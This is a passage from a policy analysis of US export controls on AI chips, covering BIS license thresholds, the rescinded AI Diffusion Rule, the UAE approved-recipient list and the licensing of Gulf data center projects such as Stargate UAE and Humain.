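An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries, which include China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who will use the computing power. BIS still does not require a license for renting out computing power.

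The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip, which is close to the figure for an H100. At that rate, about 760 chips would reach the threshold. With their servers, they would draw about a megawatt, less than one percent of the capacity at Tydal. If the chips are B300s, 200 are enough to reach the threshold.

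An operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's, and says companies may want to use their comments to contest how BIS adds up sites.

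Data centers that were supplying more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. After that they "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat.

This control does not affect an American developer that takes a whole building in Norway, but it can affect one that shares a site. If another tenant is Chinese and large enough, new chips for that data center may need a license, and the American developer's next expansion could stall. The control therefore gives American developers a reason to insist on exclusive use of a site, or at least on a promise from the operator about its other customers. Operators will have to choose between Chinese customers and an easy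 supply of chips, and those that choose the chips will have more capacity to offer everyone else.

### How does BIS decide on a license?

Under Part 750 of the EAR, BIS has nine days to start work on a license application and refer it to other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, an interagency committee reviews the case, and its chair, a Commerce Department official, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president.

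The government must resolve a license application or send it to the president within 90 days. The wait can be much longer, because the 90 days don't include time officials spend, for example, inspecting the buyer or seeking assurances from a foreign government. Both seem likely for a large data center in a country that has just come under the license requirement.

Whether a company gets a license also depends on the standard that officials apply. Under the 2023 rule, they presumed approval for most countries outside D:5 and refusal for D:5 countries, Macau and companies based in either. Under the November 2026 rule, they review data centers with large Chinese customers case by case, with no presumption either way. Officials need a reason to refuse when approval is presumed, but case-by-case review gives them the most room to negotiate because they can ask an applicant to improve its offer,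 for example on security, before they agree.

BIS can limit a license to named users, particular uses and a fixed number of chips, and require the holder to report on them. The rule for sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, goes further. It caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and requires the seller to show that the sales will not take up foundry capacity that American customers need. These conditions protect the supply of chips to data centers in the United States, which benefits frontier developers even though they are not party to the license.

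A license normally lasts four years, about as long as many AI chips stay competitive. A developer that builds in Saudi Arabia will probably have to apply to BIS again, directly or through its supplier, when it replaces its chips. Because the developer will already have invested in the site, Washington as well as the host government could then have more bargaining power over it, an effect known as the obsolescing bargain.

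A company that is refused a license has few remedies. BIS normally tells an applicant that it intends to refuse and allows 20 days for a reply, and the applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department. A refusal is harder to challenge in court than most other government decisions because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims.

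Developers also find it hard to estimate their chance of getting a license, q in the bargaining formula. One commenter on the 2022 controls asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to make sure any published data covered approvals, refusals, pending applications, applications returned without a decision and approvals with restrictive conditions. BIS replied that the law requires it to keep certain licensing information confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest. Most applicants therefore have to guess q, though Nvidia, which files many applications, can probably guess better than a developer planning its first site in the Gulf.

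### Six countries compared

The United Arab Emirates is an exception to the general pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in July. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes a carve-out for advanced computing, although some press reports took the move to mean that AI chips could go there freely. Only companies on the UAE approved list can receive controlled AI chips without a license. Local subsidiaries of American AI companies can apply to join the list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

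Learn Export Compliance's *India Is Movin' on Up* confirms that India is also in A:5, and India has no such carve-out. It now has the same status as Japan or Norway for AI chips, although the AI Diffusion Rule would have put it in a more restricted tier.

The table applies when the foreign operator is not owned by a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country, and the data center will not supply more than 12 million TPP to such companies.

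| Country | Country group | US-headquartered buyer | Foreign operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A:5 | No license | No license |
| Japan | A:5 | No license | No license |
| India | A:5 | No license | No license |
| Malaysia | Neither A nor D; named in the November 2026 rule | No license if the shipper reports | License |
| United Arab Emirates | A:5, with a carve-out for AI chips | License, unless on the approved list | License, unless on the approved list |
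| Saudi Arabia | D:3 and D:4 | License | License |

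## Has the United States ever limited how much computing its companies build abroad?

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the share of their compute that American companies could keep abroad. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply with it and has not replaced the limit. The license rules in force in December 2026 do not depend on that share, so an American company could put nine-tenths of its chips in Norway without breaking them.

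### Three tiers of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced AI models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The rule therefore required a license to send AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country.

The United States and 18 allies faced the fewest restrictions. Perkins Coie lists the allies as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of these countries could receive chips in any of them without a license if it certified that it would not misuse the chips or pass them on. BIS would normally refuse a license for Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China.

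All other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, fell into a middle tier. They included the Gulf states, but also Switzerland, India, Singapore and EU members such as Poland and Austria. BIS allocated each one 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to last from 2025 through 2027. Officials would normally approve licenses until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could double its allocation, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that no middle-tier country had a way to move up to the top tier.

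A middle-tier country's three-year allocation of 50,000 H100s would have drawn about 66 megawatts, including their servers. That is roughly half the capacity of the Tydal data center in Norway, so the allocation would not have filled one medium-sized site for a frontier developer.

BIS allowed several exceptions to the allocations. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for each recipient needed no license. A trusted company based in a middle-tier country could apply to buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). American and allied companies could apply for a broader authorization, and BIS attached its location limits to that authorization.

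### How much could a trusted company build abroad?

BIS created a simpler authorization for trusted data centers in 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule expanded it. Under the rule, an American or allied company could apply to become a "universal validated end user". A company with that status could install chips in allied and middle-tier countries without a license for each shipment and regardless of the national allocations.

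In return, it had to keep most of its compute in the United States or allied countries. Paragraph 6 of BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* barred American companies from installing more than 50 percent of their total AI computing power outside the United States, more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies, or more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

The table applies the limits to a company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, or as much compute as a million H100s. Because BIS measured compute in TPP, newer chips used up the limits faster. One B300 counts as almost four H100s.

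| Location | Most the company could install there | Power needed with H100s | Power needed with B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 500,000 | 660 megawatts | 260 megawatts |
| All middle-tier countries together | 250,000 | 330 megawatts | 130 megawatts |
| Any one middle-tier country | 70,000 | 92 megawatts | 37 megawatts |

A campus with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment could hold about 760,000 H100s or about 500,000 B300s. Each B300 uses roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and 500,000 of them would count as 1.9 million H100-equivalents. In the United Arab Emirates, the company could therefore have filled about 9 percent of such a campus with H100s, or 4 percent with B300s.

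A bigger company could have built more abroad, because the limits were shares of a company's worldwide computing power. To put one gigawatt in the Emirates, it would have needed more than 14 gigawatts of the same chips worldwide, roughly 12 times the capacity of Colossus 2. One gigawatt in Norway would have required only another gigawatt in the United States.

The 7 percent limit would therefore have prevented almost any company from building a huge campus in the Gulf, while still allowing ordinary data centers. The 50 percent limit was much looser. It would probably have constrained few American companies in 2025, because the largest sites were all in the United States, though it could have mattered later if those companies had run short of power at home.

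### Renting and training

The limits counted only chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have been limited mainly through their cloud companies. A developer could in principle have rented 70,000 H100-equivalents in the same middle-tier country from each of several cloud companies, and so had far more than 7 percent of its compute there.

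Seventy thousand H100s are also enough to train a powerful model. BIS set its threshold for advanced models at 10^26 operations, roughly double what developers had used to train the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, 70,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about six weeks.

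BIS barred companies with the authorization from doing even part of the training of a model above the threshold in a middle-tier country without permission. They could adjust a finished model there if this took no more than 25 percent as many operations as the original training. BIS expressly allowed companies to rent out compute for serving models, which implies that they could not rent it out for training the largest ones. A developer could have served its largest models from Malaysia or the Emirates but would have had to train them in the United States or an allied country unless it got permission.

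### A condition that companies could decline

No American company had to apply for the authorization. A company that wanted data centers only in Norway or Japan could have used the ordinary exception for allied countries, which had no 50 percent limit. Companies that did apply would have accepted the location limits in exchange for easier access to the middle tier, so the limits worked more like a condition on government support than a mandate.

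A company with validated end user (VEU) authorization also had to report twice a year how many chips it had and where, and give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. Its data centers could have no windows in the areas that housed servers, and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. BIS imposed these physical requirements on "all VEU data centers", which, read literally, included those in the United States.

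BIS would have used access to foreign sites to obtain better security, perhaps even at home. This is almost the reverse of gaining leverage by closing those sites. If the government had closed the middle tier completely, it would have had nothing to offer in exchange for the windowless rooms. The authorization would have given it leverage only if foreign sites were valuable to American companies and hard to use without its permission.

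### The argument over the rule

The Biden White House said the authorization would let trusted companies expand quickly while "keeping frontier training at home". A training cluster contains both the chips and the weights of an unfinished model, and the host country's government can inspect, tax or seize it. If the cluster was in the United States or an allied country, the American government could expect some influence over what happened to the chips and weights.

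Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, explained why companies left to decide for themselves might train AI in countries that pose a security risk. Data centers go where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer financial incentives, and the countries that offer these may not share American priorities or be able to keep Beijing out. Each company would gain from the cheap power, while the security risk would fall largely on the United States as a whole. A limit on location is a reasonable response to that problem, but this argument doesn't show whether 7 percent was the right number.

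The rule's supporters also saw it as diplomatic leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as an attempt to formalize the use of AI exports to win geopolitical and technological concessions. A middle-tier country that wanted a larger allocation would have had to offer the United States something in return.

Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft and others warned that the rule would make American companies lose foreign markets and push middle-tier countries toward Chinese suppliers. Brookings called the restrictions on those countries "byzantine" and predicted that the US government would create a worldwide shortage of compute. A country that expected to exceed its allocation in 2027 had a reason to start looking for another supplier in 2025, even if it preferred Nvidia.

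It is hard to say how much business China would have gained. Most of the 150 countries were unlikely to want more than 50,000 advanced chips in three years, and those that did could get more from an authorized American cloud company. For a large shift, Chinese chipmakers would also have needed enough competitive chips to export. The criticism was strongest for countries with money and ambitious plans, such as the Gulf states and India, where a refusal could have sent large orders elsewhere.

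The rule's defenders also worried most about those countries. In April 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended keeping limits similar to the caps for countries that could overtake the United States in AI, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It wanted all other countries to still be able to get small quantities of chips easily. This narrower rule would have avoided the quarrel with Switzerland and Poland while keeping the limits that most affected where very large clusters could be built.

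### The rule's long end

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that on May 13, BIS announced plans to rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the agency not to enforce it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the government objected to the rule for much the same reasons as the industry, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that BIS promised to replace it with a "much simpler rule".

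BIS had only issued a press release, although some reports at the time said it had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's location limits were still in the published regulations on August 26, 2026, more than a year later. The law firm Pillsbury says companies must decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, so a finding that the press release was a rule would have raised doubts about how BIS had suspended the earlier one.

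BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in a Federal Register notice (91 FR 74970, cited in Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that BIS kept, an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Neither limits how much compute an American company can have abroad.

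The rule may still have influenced decisions in early 2025, because for four months a company planning a large site in the middle tier had to assume that the limits might apply before the site was ready. But few companies could have redesigned, financed and started a project in that time, and by mid-May they could reasonably expect to build without the limits.

### A draft that tied chips to American investment

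Officials had several ways to replace the suspended AI Diffusion Rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of country tiers. It also described "bilateral horse-trading", in which the government would make a separate deal with each country and use chips as leverage in wider negotiations.

In February 2026, BIS sent a replacement rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Press reports in early 2026 described a draft, probably of the same rule, that would have tied very large foreign chip orders to investment in American data centers.

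This draft would have required a foreign buyer that wanted a very large cluster to help pay for more capacity in the United States, rather than capping the share of compute abroad as the AI Diffusion Rule did. This might have benefited frontier developers, because foreign money would have helped build data centers that they could rent at home. It could also have raised the cost of large foreign sites, since an operator in the Gulf would presumably have tried to recover the investment through its rents.

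The proposal did not become a general rule. The November 2026 rule covered remote access and diversion, and Morrison Foerster's summary includes no requirement to invest in the United States. The idea of exchanging chips for concessions survived in other forms. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a review of 2025 and the first half of 2026, observes that the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security.

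### What is Congress considering?

Congress has focused on keeping chips from China and ensuring that American buyers can get enough of them. In 2025, the Senate passed Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before exporters could sell them to China or other adversaries. It never became law. Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove it from that year's defense bill, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

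The administration nevertheless adopted the bill's main principles in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That rule's 50 percent cap happens to match a figure in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it restricts chip companies' sales to China, not where American companies put their own chips.

Three more bills were close to passing in early December 2026, as part of the annual defense bill:

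- The AI OVERWATCH Act, also by Banks, would ban sales of the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Before approving sales of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that they would not reduce American supply, and Congress would have 30 days to block the license. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.
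- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and would give allied governments 150 days to bring in matching controls.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. House and Senate leaders later agreed to add the three chip bills to the final package. The last approval the bills needed was from Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first supported them publicly on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites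 Politico.

Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing where senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling. In his opening statement, Scott said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As of December 4, the three bills were not yet law, and the final text of the defense bill had not been published. Their chances look good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

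Of the three, the Chip Security Act would affect American developers' foreign data centers most directly. An American company might have to let the government track its chips even in Norway, where it needs no license. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

Tracking would make a future limit on building abroad easier to enforce, though it would not stop developers from building there. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have relied on companies' own twice-yearly reports to determine whether they had exceeded the 7 percent limit for any one country. With reliable tracking, BIS could check such reports.

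The United States has never enforced a cap on the share of compute that an American company keeps abroad, and none of the three bills would create one. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, but it would still have let a company build freely in 18 allied countries if the company gave up easier access to the rest of the world.

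## How were the Gulf data centers approved?

BIS approved AI chips for the Gulf one license at a time until July 2026, when it dropped the license requirement for a short list of companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are on the list, but Anthropic is not. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no such list. Most of the published conditions applied to Gulf governments and the Gulf companies that own the data centers, and few applied to American developers.

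### Microsoft's early licenses

BIS extended its license requirement to the Gulf in October 2023, effective that November, according to the National Law Review. The first large project to need a license was a partnership between Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42. To get the money, G42 removed the equipment it had bought from the Chinese company Huawei, as The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* recounts. In December 2024, Axios reported that the US government had approved chips for a data center that Microsoft ran in the UAE. Microsoft had to keep out people who worked for organizations from embargoed countries such as China.

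Microsoft published its chip counts in November 2025. It had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025, the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. If Microsoft converted the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the first batch equals about 6,800 H100s and the second about 5,000 GB300s. Each batch would draw roughly 10 megawatts, so together they would use about a sixth of the power capacity of the Tydal data center in Norway.

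Microsoft said it used these chips to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Frontier models were therefore running in the Gulf before either developer had its own data center there.

### The May 2025 framework and Stargate UAE

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and agreed on a much larger plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42 would lead a group of American partners in building it, starting with one gigawatt. The two governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

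The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction began in 2025. The campus was to cover 26 square kilometers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Nvidia is to supply GB300 systems, and American customers will use and resell most of the computing power, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

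Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 GB300s, at about two kilowatts per chip, and the whole five-gigawatt campus would power about 2.5 million. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the US and UAE governments had a preliminary understanding on 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE. At that rate, filling the campus would take about five years.

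The framework described what both governments hoped for, but Nvidia still needed an export license from BIS before it could ship anything.

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters. The White House described the investment promise more strictly at the time, saying the UAE would build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE.

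### Saudi Arabia's Humain

In the same week of May 2025, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain immediately said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud division, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI among Humain's later partners. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public but had not set a date.

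Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor. Its most important project for frontier developers is a planned 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, which it announced with xAI in November 2025. The data center would be about 40 percent the size of xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

Humain's actual orders have been smaller. In October 2026, it announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports Humain's estimate that the expansion will involve about 27,000 chips, so the American customer's share would be about 16,000. The first chips are due in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest in 2027.

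### From announcement to working chips

The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025, about six months after their projects became public. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which is about 2.1 billion TPP, or 130,000 H100-equivalents. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE's basic allocation for all of 2025 through 2027 would have been 790 million TPP.

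G42's approval could have filled only about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, because 35,000 GB300s draw about 70 megawatts. The remaining chips needed separate licenses, probably in an American partner's name. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, none of them for G42, after the UAE drew up plans to invest a matching amount in the United States.

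| Project | Announced | US permission | Wait | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft with G42 | April 2024 | By December 2024 | Up to 8 months | By November 2025 |
| G42's own purchases | May 15, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 6 months | First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE due in 2026 |
| OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | May 22, 2025 | July 10, 2026, at the latest | Up to 14 months | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
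| Humain | May 13, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | 6 months | AMD chips by August 31, 2026 |

The first large systems Humain brought online after its approval appear to have used AMD chips. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere by the end of August 2026. That was nine months after the approval and more than 15 months after Humain's launch.

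The wait is longer in Abu Dhabi. On November 17, 2026, 18 months after the announcement, a release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as due by the end of the year.

Licensing probably accounts for little of that time. G42 had to put up buildings and power lines before it could install any chips, and it could do so while BIS considered the applications. A six-month wait hurts a developer far more if the building is already finished, such as when an operator replaces old chips or rents out an existing site. Uncertainty about the licenses may still have slowed the Gulf projects by making lenders cautious or leading the partners to build the first phase in smaller steps.

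### Who had to accept which terms?

| Condition | Whom it bound | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment | G42 | 2024 |
| Keep out staff of organizations from embargoed countries | Microsoft | By December 2024 |
| Cut AI ties with China | The UAE | May 2025 |
| Invest in American data centers | The UAE | May 2025, reaffirmed July 2026 |
| Meet security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain | November 2025 |
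| Install monitoring to US specifications | G42 | February 2026 |
| Become US companies or seek approval again | G42 and its affiliate Core42 | By April 6, 2027 |

Only one condition in the table bound an American company, and it applied to Microsoft as a data center operator. The table does not mention OpenAI, although Stargate UAE exists largely to supply OpenAI. Some of these conditions will indirectly affect an American developer that rents from a Gulf operator, for example if G42's monitoring covers the halls where the developer's models run.

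The UAE's promise to invest is the hardest to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) states that the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, but gives no amount or deadline. Matching the dollars spent would also differ from matching the megawatts built, because building costs vary between countries. Emirati funds were already large investors in the United States, so an investment they would have made anyway could count toward the promise.

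The Commerce Department did not spell out Humain's security and reporting requirements when it announced the company's approval. According to Semafor, Saudi Arabia relies heavily on American technology but has warmer ties to Chinese companies than the UAE does. A promise to avoid Chinese equipment would therefore require a bigger sacrifice from Saudi Arabia than it did from the UAE.

### What did the July 2026 rule change?

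On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the legal text in the Federal Register, keeps the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempts shipments in which the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. The seller and any intermediaries do not have to be on the list.

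The list has three parts:

- Government agencies of the UAE, including its armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

A listed company can receive any number of chips. The American companies can also get other controlled goods without a license, such as thermal cameras for guarding data centers, but G42 and Core42 can get only the chips this way.

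An approval covers the named company's subsidiaries but not its parent. SpaceX owns xAI, but the approval is in xAI's name, so SpaceX would probably need its own license or entry to take delivery of chips in Abu Dhabi.

The approval does not lift BIS's other controls on who uses chips and how, including the November 2026 control on data centers with large Chinese customers.

BIS justified the change by citing more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the UAE's own export control system, and the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the operation began, they went directly to the White House and pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defense partner in 2016. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* relays this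 account from the Wall Street Journal.

BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers military and satellite equipment, to spare exporters only about 50 license applications a year. The figure is low because one application can cover thousands of chips. The listed companies gained certainty, since they can now sign a lease in Abu Dhabi without guessing whether BIS will approve the hardware.

That certainty is limited because BIS could presumably shorten the list as quickly as it issued the rule, which had no comment period and took effect the same day.

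### Companies that are not on the list

Anthropic is the only one of the five best-known frontier developers missing from the list. BIS gave no reason for leaving it out, and the rule contains no criteria that explain why these eight American companies qualified. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to several developers, is also missing.

A company not on the list can ask to join it. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within five more days. This process is faster than an ordinary license application, and the Defense and Energy departments have no stated role in the decision. The Secretary can reject a company or approve it for only some kinds of goods.

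A developer that is not yet on the list, such as Anthropic, can still apply for ordinary licenses. It can also use the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft in the UAE, as Microsoft customers who use Anthropic's models already do. Renting a whole cluster would be riskier, because every end user has to be on the list. BIS might object if an unlisted developer were the only company using the chips, even if a listed cloud company had received them.

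MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that backs Stargate, is not on the list either. BIS wrote that it intends to review license applications involving MGX favorably, which also drew criticism.

### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two have not become US companies by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The regulation itself is stricter, because the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. A change of ownership alone would therefore not be enough.

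BIS did not define what would make G42 a US company. People familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that G42 planned for American investors to own most of the company. By September, talks about selling a majority stake were still exploratory, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. As of early December, four months remained.

The Next Web argues that each Emirati concession has won only temporary permission. This fits G42, which gave up Huawei in 2024, accepted American monitoring in February 2026 and must now change its nationality or ask for permission again. The argument applies less well to the American companies on the list, because their approvals have no end date.

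If G42's approval lapsed, the effect on OpenAI would depend on who takes delivery of the chips at Stargate UAE. Shipments to G42 would need a license again, even if OpenAI were the only user of the chips, but shipments to Oracle for installation in a building owned by G42 probably would not. The partners therefore have a reason to place future orders in an American company's name, with G42 as the landlord. Chips already installed could presumably stay, because the license requirement covers shipments and transfers.

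### What still needs a license in Saudi Arabia and Qatar?

The UAE was the first Arab country to join country group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in group D:4, and the November 2026 rule put that group's license requirement back into the regulations, as Morrison Foerster explains.

In both countries, every shipment or local transfer of controlled AI chips needs a license, whether the recipient is Humain, a Qatari ministry or Amazon. The requirement includes the weaker data center chips just below the main limit. Neither country has an approved list that a developer could join.

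A company does not need a chip license to build a data center or to rent computing power from one that already has its chips. Humain's unnamed American customer may therefore never have to apply to BIS for its 50 megawatts, but it depends on licenses issued to Humain or a supplier. The November 2025 approval might cover the 27,000 chips in the October announcement if Humain has not already used it up. The chips due in 2027 are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and each will count as more than one GB300.

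Officials generally presume approval for countries like these, so a refusal would be unusual. But a developer choosing between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi now has to allow for months of waiting in Riyadh, which it can avoid in Abu Dhabi if it is on the UAE list.

### The war with Iran

The war that helped the UAE get its chips began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

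Iran threatened Stargate UAE directly in April. Its armed forces released a video with a purported map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was a target during the war.

Emirati officials then began to redesign the campus, six people told Reuters in September. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, mountain sites for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, and defenses against missiles and drones. The first phase will probably continue at its original site with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress."

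Spreading the project across several sites would prevent one strike from destroying all of it, but would make the campus less attractive for training models, though not for serving them. The one-gigawatt first phase would still be large enough for a major training cluster if the partners finish it in one place.

Redesign will also cost money and may delay later phases, though Reuters could not determine the cost or the length of any delay. Insurers and lenders will presumably charge more for a site that Iran has named as a target. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for countries that had sold themselves as safe havens.

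In the bargaining formula, the war lowered the value of a Gulf site, V_abroad, and raised the chance of permission, q. Suppose a site in the UAE was worth 95 to a developer before the war and the chance of a license was 60 percent. Its expected value was 57, not counting moving costs. If permission is now certain, the developer is worse off than before the war only if the site's value fell by more than 40 percent. A company that only serves models there might accept the risk of an attack, because it can redirect users to other sites during one, but a company in the middle of a long training run has more to lose.

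A developer in Saudi Arabia faces some of the same danger as in the UAE, but without the easier licensing. Saudi Arabia is therefore less attractive for now, unless Humain offers cheaper power or better terms.

### Is frontier computing moving offshore?

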